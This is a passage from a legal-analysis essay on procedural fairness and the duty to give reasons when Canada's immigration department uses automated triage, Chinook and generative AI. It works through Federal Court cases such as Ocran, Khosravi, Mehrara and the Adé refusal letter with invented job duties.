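Now suppose the teacher includes a letter from a school confirming that she works there. The software approves her eligibility. While checking admissibility, an officer phones the school, and a clerk says no one by that name works there.

Before finding misrepresentation, the officer must tell the teacher what the clerk said and let her reply. A vague reference to "concerns about your documents" would not be enough. She might be able to show that she retired after the school wrote the letter and that the clerk checked only the current staff. The automatic approval does not reduce her right to reply, because it covered her eligibility, not misrepresentation.

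The officer would not normally have to mention the automated approval, since the accusation concerns the letter, but knowing about it might help the teacher. A misrepresentation must be material, meaning that it causes or could cause an error in applying the Act. If the software approved her because of her travel history and did not use the letter, she could argue that the letter made no difference. She would probably lose, because a possible error is enough, and an officer assessing her eligibility might have relied on the letter. But she cannot make this argument properly unless she knows how IRCC found her eligible.

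The officer may have phoned the school because IRCC's fraud software selected her file for its resemblance to earlier cases of misrepresentation. If the officer relies only on the clerk's answer, that answer is the case she has to meet. If the officer also holds the resemblance against her, she has a strong argument that she should be told about it and allowed to explain it. How much detail IRCC would have to give is unsettled.

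That argument remains open after *Mehrara*. Justice Battista accepted that a tool that mines old files for patterns raises legitimate concerns, and that bias could result if its categories reached officers. He rejected the complaint because there was evidence of a firewall and anti-bias process between the tool and the officers' software, and no risk indicator appeared on Mehrara's file. He said the result might be different if one did.

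In a more serious case, officials who wanted to cancel a person's refugee status relied on a comparison of photographs. The refugee asked how they had obtained and compared the pictures, but the tribunal refused to require an answer. The Federal Court used the *Baker* factors to determine how much fairness was due. The comparison was evidence against the refugee, and nobody could test its reliability without knowing the method. The teacher's eligibility approval is in her favour, so the argument for disclosing how the software reached it is weaker. The argument is stronger for a fraud pattern that an officer uses against her, which is much more like the photo comparison.

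Even if the officer breaks these rules, the teacher may get no remedy. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach*, describes a case about referrals to admissibility hearings in which the applicants were denied procedural fairness. The court still let the decision stand because their proposed submissions would not have changed it. The teacher would be in a better position than those applicants, because her evidence that she had only recently retired could well change the result.

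### Approved automatically, then overturned on eligibility

In this version, the teacher sends only an honest letter about her retirement and the sale of her flat. The software approves her eligibility, but the officer reads the letter, decides she has too little to go home to, and refuses the visa.

If the software had never processed the file, the officer could have refused her for this reason without warning, because the concern comes from her own letter and from the requirement to leave on time. An earlier approval she knew nothing about does not obviously change that. If the officer relied instead on something from outside the application, such as an anonymous tip that she planned to stay with her daughter for good, the officer would have to let her answer it, as with any other applicant.

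No court appears to have ruled on whether IRCC must also tell her that software had found her eligible. IRCC can argue that the approval was an internal step and was not part of the case against her. IRCC also states publicly that an officer can overturn the software's finding, so she had no legitimate expectation that it would stand.

The law usually gives more protection to someone who loses a benefit than to someone who applies for one. A restaurant owner whose licence is about to be cancelled, for example, can expect more warning than a newcomer seeking a licence. The teacher could reply that she is owed this greater protection, but she never had the visa and lost only a finding that she had not been told about and could not have relied on.

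Her better argument is that she cannot challenge the reversal without knowing about it. She might argue that the officer had no power to replace a completed finding, or that, since officers had approved 99 per cent of comparable applicants, the officer who refused her should have explained what made her different. Neither argument is sure to succeed, and the officer could answer the second by pointing to the letter. But no judge will consider either argument if IRCC doesn't tell her about the reversal.

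That is a stronger reason to tell her after the refusal, when she is deciding whether to go to court, than to warn her beforehand. Before the decision, she would still have to answer the same concern about her flat, and knowing the software's output would not help her do it.

An officer assessing her file as part of the quality-assurance sample would not know about the approval and could not mention it. IRCC would have to add that information after the officer recorded a decision.

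### Never approved automatically and refused

The teacher's sister has never been to Canada. The software leaves her file to an officer, who assesses everything and refuses her because her savings are too small. IRCC clearly had to accept and consider her evidence. If the officer thought her bank statement was fake, IRCC also had to give her a chance to respond.

Current case law does not require IRCC to tell the applicant which tier the software put her in. The tier is not a finding about her, and she can challenge the officer's view of her savings without knowing it.

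Her position would be stronger if the officer had used the tier as evidence, for example by writing "not routine according to triage, so ties to China doubtful" in the notes. She could then reasonably argue that it was unfair for the officer to rely on information she had never seen and could not have expected to answer. She could also point out that IRCC tells its officers not to draw this conclusion from the tier.

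She might also try to hold IRCC to its public statements that applications its tools do not treat as routine go to an officer for a full review. Under *Baker*, a clear promise about procedure can entitle a person to that procedure, but not to a visa. It is arguable whether a general description on a website is clear enough. It is also unsettled whether the delay caused by sorting could ever require IRCC to give her notice, for instance if a slower route made her miss her mother's funeral.

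### Asking which tool was used

Applicants have repeatedly asked the Federal Court to find IRCC's use of software unfair, or at least to make IRCC explain it, with little success.

K.C. William Luk, who represented himself, wanted to study baking and pastry arts management in Canada. He told IRCC that his purpose was to qualify for permanent residence, and an officer was not satisfied that he would leave at the end of his authorized stay. Luk claimed that an "inanimate object" had refused him and suggested that "KL", the initials in the file notes, might belong to an assistant "filling in for the computer".

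In *Luk*, Justice Aylen found no evidence that an algorithm had decided the application. She added that even if an algorithm had helped, that alone would not have made the process unfair, because fairness would depend on the procedure followed and the reasons given. Lawyers cite *Luk* for this second point, but she was answering a hypothetical question. The decision also leaves open a challenge by an applicant who can show what the software did and how it made the process unfair.

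The other challenges failed for similar reasons. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), which Mondaq summarizes, a woman who was denied an open work permit inferred that the officer had simply relied on software, because her relatives had received nearly identical reasons. The court pointed out that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It dismissed her other concerns, including the speed of the decision, as speculation.

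In *Dhaliwal* (2025), Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal argued before the Federal Court that Chinook had denied him the right to be heard, because the refusal did not analyse his evidence. The judge replied that ignoring evidence is mainly an issue of reasonableness, whether or not artificial intelligence helped to make the decision. In any case, Dhaliwal had given IRCC no evidence of the family ties in India that he later relied on in court.

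All of these challenges concerned Chinook or unidentified algorithms. Karas and Asadi also discuss only Chinook cases in their July 2026 survey, and no ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with the software that approves eligibility. The closest is *Pjetracaj*. Besides defending his finances, Pjetracaj argued that the officer had improperly delegated the decision to Chinook. He offered the court a few pages of an article that IRCC and Department of Justice staff had prepared for a 2019 lawyers' conference. The article described the China and India pilot.

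Justice Go refused to admit it, noting that it did not seem to be about Chinook, had nothing to do with an application from Albania, and expressly said there were no automatic refusals. The ruling was sensible on the evidence she had. However, IRCC's *Question Period Note* confirms that the department's models now cover every country, so a current description of them would have been relevant to Albanian files. Even with that description, Pjetracaj would probably still have lost, since his complaint was about a refusal and a different tool.

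The judgment also requires "clear evidence" before an officer's use of Chinook can call a decision into question. Mondaq suggests that this may be developing into a new standard of proof. It also states, mistakenly, that there was no evidence the officer had used Chinook. The file notes recorded its use, but the judge found no evidence that Chinook had made the decision. Pjetracaj therefore knew which tool the officer had used but could not show what difference it had made.

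### Evidence that IRCC holds

Mehrara argued that the official record was incomplete because it left out what Chinook had shown the officer. According to Prehar, the court in *Ocran* did not decide a similar complaint about missing spreadsheets.

Courts have overturned decisions because of incomplete records, but Justice Battista distinguished those cases. In them, evidence the applicant had submitted was missing from the record, so nobody could be sure that the decision-maker had received it. Mehrara complained instead that the court could not see everything the officer had seen. Justice Battista held that the proper remedy was a motion under Rule 17 of the court's immigration rules, which requires IRCC to produce all relevant documents in its possession. Mehrara did not bring one because IRCC deletes the material every day and would have had nothing to produce.

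He decided the point anyway. The officer's working notes were temporary reminders, which her final notes had replaced, and there were no risk indicators on the file. Apart from the working notes, everything in the spreadsheet was also in IRCC's case management system. None of it was relevant, because Mehrara's main complaint, on which she won, was that the reasons did not fit her evidence, and the court could judge that from the reasons and the evidence alone.

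Disclosure therefore matters little if the officer's mistake is visible in the refusal, but much more if the software affected the application in a way the reasons don't show, as would have happened if an officer had overturned the teacher's automatic approval.

If an officer overturned an approval, the applicant would have to allege this before she could get the documents showing it. An applicant outside Canada normally has 60 days after learning of a refusal to ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge it. IRCC has to produce the full record only if a judge grants permission, and what counts as relevant to that record depends on the errors she alleged at the start. An access-to-information request might help, but could easily take longer than 60 days.

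Other ways of getting evidence are expensive. Mehrara's lawyer cross-examined the officer, who testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. Tao supplied an affidavit of 1,105 pages, most of it exhibits. The judge accepted it as useful background but gave no weight to the parts that argued the case. Few people would pay for that kind of evidence to save a three-week holiday. Karas makes the broader point that applicants have to show how technology affected the decision but often cannot get the information they need.

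In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly concludes from *Mehrara* that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the use of such technology. On his reading, IRCC must disclose more only if the reasons themselves suggest that software was used in a way that might make the decision unfair or unreasonable. He knew of no Canadian case in which that had happened. He relates this limit on disclosure to deliberative secrecy, the general rule that courts do not examine a decision-maker's internal thinking without some sign that it was unlawful.

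That rule makes more sense for an officer's passing thoughts than for the eligibility software. An automatic approval is a recorded finding on a question the Act requires IRCC to answer, and disclosing it would not reveal how the officer reasoned. Justice Battista himself quoted a warning from the Federal Court of Appeal that withholding the information behind a decision can immunize it from review. He added that IRCC's daily deletion of material produced by its processing tools "may not reflect best practice".

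A court could ease the problem without assuming that software is suspect. If an applicant showed from IRCC's own publications that software approves eligibility in her programme, the court could expect IRCC to state whether software had approved eligibility in her case. Looking up one entry would be much easier for IRCC than reconstructing it from the outside would be for her. She would still have to prove that something had gone wrong.

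### How much IRCC could disclose

The risk of fraud is a good reason for IRCC to keep its exact triage rules secret, but the teacher needs to know much less than a fraudster would want to know.

| What IRCC could tell a refused applicant | How it would help her | What a fraudster could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether eligibility software processed her file | She could ask for the right records | Almost nothing, since IRCC publishes a list of its tools |
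| Whether it approved her eligibility | She would know that an officer had reversed the finding | A little, by comparing many applicants |
| What kinds of information it used | She could point out a wrong travel record or an unread letter | Which facts are worth inventing |
| The exact rules and thresholds | She could test whether the rules were sound | How to design an application that meets them |

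IRCC already makes a disclosure like the one in the first row when it records in the file notes that Chinook was used. It says Chinook makes no decisions, yet according to Tao it does not record the use of its other tools, including the one that approves eligibility. The notes that IRCC began sending with refusal letters in July 2025 do not mention Chinook, so an applicant still has to request the rest of her file to find out whether it was used.

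Giving every applicant the information in the second row carries some risk, because a dishonest consultant with hundreds of clients could compare the results and work out some of the rules. The risk would be much smaller if IRCC told only people whose automatic approval an officer had overturned. Bellissimo's figures for China suggest that there would be few of them, and each would have been refused despite fitting the rules.

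For the last two rows, IRCC could give the details to a judge and the applicant's lawyer under a confidentiality order. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that prisoners whom officials had moved to higher security should have received the scoring matrix for the computerized scale used to reclassify them, because they could not respond properly to a score without knowing how it was calculated. But their liberty was at stake, the score counted against them, and a prison statute required disclosure, so a visitor whose software result was favourable has a much weaker claim to see the rules.

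Notice is also of limited use if the applicant cannot act on it, an objection Tao takes from Daly. The sister would gain little from learning that she was in Tier 2 unless she could correct the information that put her there. But if the teacher learned that an officer had overturned her approval, she would have new arguments to make in court.

Daly suggests that critics look to access-to-information requests and new legislation instead of judicial review. The Canadian Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law* (2025), a letter to IRCC, also calls for legislation. Without revealing any triage rule, a short regulation could require IRCC to record every automatic eligibility approval in the file notes and to tell a refused applicant if an officer had overturned that approval.

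## The duty to give reasons

A refused applicant relies on the officer's reasons to learn why she was refused, and a judge relies on them to tell whether the officer considered her case. Canadian law mostly requires reasons for decisions that go against someone, so nobody has to explain an automatic eligibility approval. An officer who later refuses the same applicant can write lawful reasons without mentioning that approval.

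### When IRCC owes reasons

Before *Baker*, the common law did not generally require Canadian officials to explain their decisions. Mavis Baker's refusal letter gave no reasons, and her lawyer had to ask for the notes of the junior officer who had reviewed her file. The officer had dwelt on her mental illness, her eight children and the burden he expected her to place on the welfare system. The Supreme Court held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, especially when a decision matters greatly to the person, and accepted the notes as the reasons in her case. It then set the refusal aside because the notes would make a reasonable reader doubt that the officer was impartial, which Baker could not have shown without them.

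Procedural fairness determines whether IRCC owes reasons, and courts review the quality of those reasons for reasonableness. If an officer owes reasons and gives none, the process is unfair, and judges decide this without deferring to the officer. Reasons that are illogical or ignore important evidence may make a decision unreasonable even if the process was fair. Judges defer more to the officer on reasonableness because Parliament gave the decision to the officer. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Newfoundland Nurses* (2011) that poor reasons are not in themselves a breach of fairness. The remedy is usually the same on either ground.

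IRCC has sent reasons, in the form of the officer's decision note, with most temporary-residence refusals since 29 July 2025 and most permanent-residence refusals since 26 May 2026, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The officer who made the final decision writes the note. People refused an electronic travel authorization do not receive one, and neither do people who apply on humanitarian grounds, as Baker did.

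IRCC may remove sensitive parts of a note before sending it. It therefore tells applicants who go to the Federal Court that they should state they have not received reasons, even if they have a note. The court can then request the complete reasons and check whether IRCC removed anything.

### What *Vavilov* requires

The current test for reasonableness comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for the children of foreign government employees. The court found the decision unreasonable, partly because the Registrar had not dealt with strong legal arguments that the exception applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic immunity.

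Under *Vavilov*, a reasonable decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility", and the facts and the law support it. If an officer refuses the teacher from Chengdu, a reader should be able to see what the officer relied on, follow the reasoning to the refusal, and find that it supports the result. The sale of her flat could support a doubt that she will go home. Her wish to see her daughter would not be enough by itself, since most people who visit relatives have the same wish.

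The officer must also respond to the main evidence. If the teacher's best point is that she went home on time after her last visit, the officer should explain why that is not enough. The officer does not have to discuss every bank statement, and a small mistake will not undo the decision.

How much an officer must explain depends on the stakes and the setting. Someone who faces deportation to danger can expect much fuller reasons than someone who wants a three-week holiday. Judges also accept that visa officers have many files to decide. The Federal Court's *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) adopted a summary of the law that allows officers to be brief but says they must set out the key steps in their analysis and respond to the core of the applicant's submissions.

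The officer's own reasons have to justify a refusal, even if a sensible officer could have refused the application. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case*, reports on *Bista*, in which an officer had denied a woman from Nepal a permit to study at a Montreal college. The minister's lawyer tried to fill obvious gaps in the officer's reasoning, but the court would not allow it and sent the application back to IRCC.

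### Why the software's part goes unexplained

An approval normally needs no reasons. If an automatic approval ever reached a judge, under *Vavilov* the judge could look at the record and the result instead. The record would consist of the teacher's data and the secret triage rules the software applied to it.

The missing explanation can still matter to the teacher later. Suppose software approves her eligibility this year, and in two years an officer refuses her on the same facts. *Vavilov* requires officials to explain a departure from a long-standing practice, but one earlier visa is hardly a practice, and officers may decide each application afresh. She could fairly ask what had changed, but if the earlier file records only that software approved her, the officer has no earlier reasoning to compare with the new decision.

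An officer who refuses an application must give reasons, but only for the ground of refusal. The teacher's sister can expect an explanation of why the officer found her savings too small, but not of why the software left her file for an officer to decide.

It is less clear whether an officer who overturns the teacher's automatic approval must mention it in the reasons. The approval is neither evidence nor an argument that she submitted, so the officer arguably does not have to respond to it. But a judge who found both an eligibility approval and a refusal on eligibility in the file might reasonably expect a sentence about the change.

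### How little was enough in *Ocran*

The Federal Court's *Ocran v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022) shows how much a judge may excuse in an officer's reasons. Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to take a two-year business diploma in Calgary, and her uncle, a taxi driver there, had promised to pay. In December 2020, an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused her application in a letter that cited her travel history, family ties, purpose of visit and finances.

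The file notes were longer but still general in places. The officer referred to her "prior travel history or lack thereof", which would fit any applicant. Other parts were specific, such as her age and her work for her parents' business. Justice Little considered whether each ground was reasonable and did not discuss template wording.

He agreed that the officer had not explained why Ocran's study plan was unreasonable, and thought her career arguably did lead to a business diploma. But he did not set the refusal aside on that ground, because her account of her career goals was vague and visa officers do not have to give detailed reasons.

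In the notes, the officer wrote only that Ocran's travel history was not a significant point in her favour, but the letter gave it as a reason for refusing her. The judge held that the officer must have counted it against her, and that this was an error but not serious enough to outweigh the other three grounds. A letter assembled from standard headings could easily contain this kind of mismatch, although the judge did not look into how it arose.

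The officer wrote that the money did not appear sufficient or available, but gave no figures. Justice Little calculated that the two years would cost about $58,000. The applicant's uncle had about $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a registered investment account, which is harder to draw on. The judge concluded that the officer "must have considered the cost" and could reasonably have found the cash insufficient.

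That was generous to the officer. Judges may read short reasons alongside the file, but they are not supposed to supply reasons the officer never gave. Ocran's uncle had, in total, about twice the cost of the programme, and the notes do not show that the officer compared the cost with the cash alone.

Lawyers remember Ocran's case for Chinook, although Chinook made almost no difference to the result. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, calls it a test case. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the department chose it to settle whether court records are incomplete when they leave out Chinook's spreadsheets. Justice Little declined to rule on that question because Ocran had never complained about the record.

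### When stock sentences miss the point

Kimia Khosravi, an Iranian oil and gas engineer with an MBA, began guiding tours part-time and eventually left engineering for tourism. She wanted to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran, and applied to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management at Niagara College.

In *Khosravi*, the officer found that the diploma was at a lower level than Khosravi's earlier studies, seemed redundant given her education and work, and was not worth its cost. Justice Grammond described these findings as three boilerplate sentences that often appear in refusals. They might be good objections to another student's plan, but Khosravi was an engineer with an MBA who wanted to run a hotel, and someone making that change may well need a lower-level course in a new field. The judge thought one sentence might have been enough to explain why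 the course was redundant, but the officer gave no such explanation.

He did not blame Chinook, but he suspected that the officer had picked out a few facts and generated the reasons by ticking matching boxes. A short display of Khosravi's file might show an engineering career, an MBA and an expensive diploma, and each stock sentence follows easily from those facts. An officer would have to read her study plan to learn that she wanted to open a hotel.

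Stock wording is not unlawful in itself. Karas and Asadi discuss *Safarian* (2023), in which the officer's notes were mostly stock wording that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use such wording if they have considered the facts, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.

Ocran lost and Khosravi won largely because of what they had submitted. Ocran's plan was vague, so general reasons were enough to answer it. Khosravi had explained her change of career in detail, and the officer's sentences did not address this. A specific account of an applicant's plans therefore makes it easier for a judge to notice if nobody dealt with it.

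### The scientist and the robot panels

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist working in Canada. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) recounts the case, which the *Toronto Star* first reported. Adé has a doctorate from the Sorbonne in the immunology of ageing and was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University. According to the refusal letter, her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The duties it listed included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work Adé had never done or claimed to have done.

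According to a disclaimer in the letter, an officer had verified all content produced by generative AI, and IRCC had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision. The *Star*, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, reported that this was believed to be the first time IRCC had explicitly referred to such a tool in a refusal. Adé's lawyer said that the tool had "hallucinated" her job description and that he would love to see what the officer saw. IRCC reopened the file after he asked for reconsideration.

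IRCC does not appear to have explained publicly how the false duties got into the letter, and its general statements about its use of AI are hard to reconcile. In its February briefing note, IRCC told the minister it does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". But the minister's press secretary, quoted in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, listed "generating summaries for officers" among the tasks the department's AI tools perform. She also said AI plays no role in decisions.

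Those statements are consistent only if "supporting" a decision is read so narrowly that it excludes summarizing the file. If an officer learns what an applicant does for a living from a summary, an error in the summary can determine whether the officer thinks the applicant qualifies.

The AI also may not have invented anything. Moving2Canada (2026) reports that the occupation code IRCC cited was completely different from the one Adé had used. The tool might have invented duties to match the wrong code, someone might have mixed up two applicants' files, or an officer might have pasted in a note from another case. IRCC could probably find out which happened by comparing the generated text, Adé's documents and the officer's notes.

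### What a bad refusal reveals about who read the file

Whatever caused the error, it is strong evidence that nobody properly checked the letter against Adé's documents. An officer who did would have noticed the mismatch between immunology and building robot panels. But the error doesn't prove that nobody opened her file, because the officer could have read other parts of it.

One letter is also weak evidence of how often officers fail to check. In an invented example, a tool puts the wrong job duties into 1,000 draft refusals. Officers compare 900 of the drafts with the files and catch every error but one. They sign the other 100 without checking. IRCC therefore sends 101 faulty letters, 100 of them unchecked, even though officers checked nine drafts in ten. A lawyer who sees one of these letters can be almost certain that the officer did not check it, but cannot conclude that officers rarely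 check.

Stock sentences are much weaker evidence, because officers may use them to save time whether they have read every page or none. Immigration lawyer Jacqueline Bonisteel told Global News that almost every refusal now contains "canned lines", whereas five years ago the explanations at least suggested that an officer had engaged with the evidence. She blames both the technology and pressure on officers to decide quickly. But Ocran's notes, from December 2020, already included some very general wording, so the change may be smaller than she remembers.

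An unconvincing result is also weak evidence that nobody properly reviewed the file. Nalini Reddy, another lawyer, told Global News about a client who was refused a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada. The client's partner is Canadian, but her children, relatives and friends are in the Philippines. Reddy concludes that nobody properly reviewed the evidence. She may be right, but the officer in Ocran's case gave more weight to an uncle in Calgary than to parents and siblings who were all in Ghana, and Justice Little upheld that. An officer could likewise have read about the children of Reddy's client and decided that her partner was the stronger tie, though adequate reasons would have mentioned the children.

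Some lawyers also point to the Federal Court's caseload. According to Global News, the court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025. IRCC denies that technology is to blame and cites several other causes. Higher refusal rates would send more people to court even if officers read every file as carefully as before.

Good reasons do not prove that an officer read the file either. Judges have been able to treat a specific, accurate response to the evidence as a sign that somebody thought about the evidence, because such a response was hard to write otherwise. If software can summarize a file well and draft a response, an officer could sign accurate, detailed reasons without reading any of the applicant's documents. Adé's lawyer could spot the error because it was absurd, but it would be much harder to detect that a summary had left out one important sentence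 from Adé's employer.

### What the Directive adds for refusals

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more than the common law does. Under the 2023 version, clients who are denied a benefit or service must get a meaningful, plain-language explanation that covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors behind the decision. The table compares these requirements with what Ocran and Adé received. It only illustrates what refusals contain, because the Directive may not have applied to them. IRCC says that Chinook does not make or recommend decisions, and it is unclear whether the Directive covered the tool in Adé's case.

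| What the Directive asks for | Ocran's letter and notes, as quoted in the judgment | Adé's letter, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role | Nothing | Generative AI supported processing but did not make or recommend the decision |
| The data it used | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| The criteria it applied | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| Its output, and how to interpret it | Nothing | False job duties, apparently not labelled as generated text |
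| The main factors in the decision | Four grounds and the officer's short notes | Her duties did not match the experience she claimed |

The disclaimer in Adé's letter helped her lawyer identify a possible cause of the mistake. It would have been more useful if IRCC had shown which sentences the tool generated and which documents it used. The lawyer could then have seen quickly whether the tool had misread Adé's employment letter or never received it.

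If an officer overturns the teacher's automatic approval and IRCC denies her a visa, the Directive gives her a good argument that IRCC must explain the software's role and output, because software made part of the decision. IRCC could answer that the officer caused the denial and the software only helped the teacher. But the Directive covers partial automation, and its list of what must be explained includes the system's output, with no exception for favourable output.

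The argument is weaker for her sister. The software made no finding about her eligibility, and IRCC can say that it only sent her file to an officer. Explaining how the software sorted her file might still help her understand a delay, but not why the officer thought her savings were too small.

Because the Directive is government policy and not a statute, neither woman could easily enforce it. At most, they might argue that its wording gave them a legitimate expectation of an explanation.

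### Two ways to refuse the teacher

Suppose the teacher has told IRCC about her retirement and the sale of her flat, and an officer overturns her automatic approval. The officer might write:

> I have reviewed the application. The applicant's ties to her country of residence are limited. The purpose of her visit does not appear reasonable given her circumstances. On balance, I am not satisfied that she will leave Canada at the end of her authorized stay. Application refused.

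These reasons are inadequate. The officer could attach them to thousands of files without changing a word. The officer doesn't mention the teacher's strongest evidence, that she went home on time after her last visit, or explain why her ties are limited. It is also hard to see why a three-week visit to her daughter is unreasonable. A judge might guess that the officer was worried about the flat, but under *Vavilov* the officer has to provide that reasoning.

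A better version might be:

> The applicant wants to spend three weeks with her daughter in Vancouver. She visited two years ago and went home on time, which counts in her favour. Since then she has retired and sold her flat. She writes that she will rent another flat in Chengdu, but she has supplied no lease and names no close relative there. I give these changes more weight than her earlier visit, because they removed most of what she had to return to. I am not satisfied that she will leave on time.

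These reasons are probably adequate, even though another officer might well have given her the visa. They deal with her best evidence, identify what has changed and explain why the change matters more. She can also tell from them that, if she has signed a lease, she can apply again and include it.

The better version is about 90 words long and would take two minutes to type at 45 words a minute. If Ziaie Moayyed's figure is right, that is more time than officers spend on a whole temporary-residence application. IRCC could not expect reasons like these on every refusal without giving officers more time or letting software draft them. If software drafted them, the officer would have to check each sentence against the file, or IRCC could repeat the mistake it made with Adé.

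Even the better version does not mention the software. The officer could add: "Software had approved her eligibility. I have replaced that finding for the reasons above." Current case law does not clearly require this. The full explanation that the Directive describes would also include the data and criteria the software had used. IRCC would have to add those itself, because it does not give its visitor-visa officers that information.
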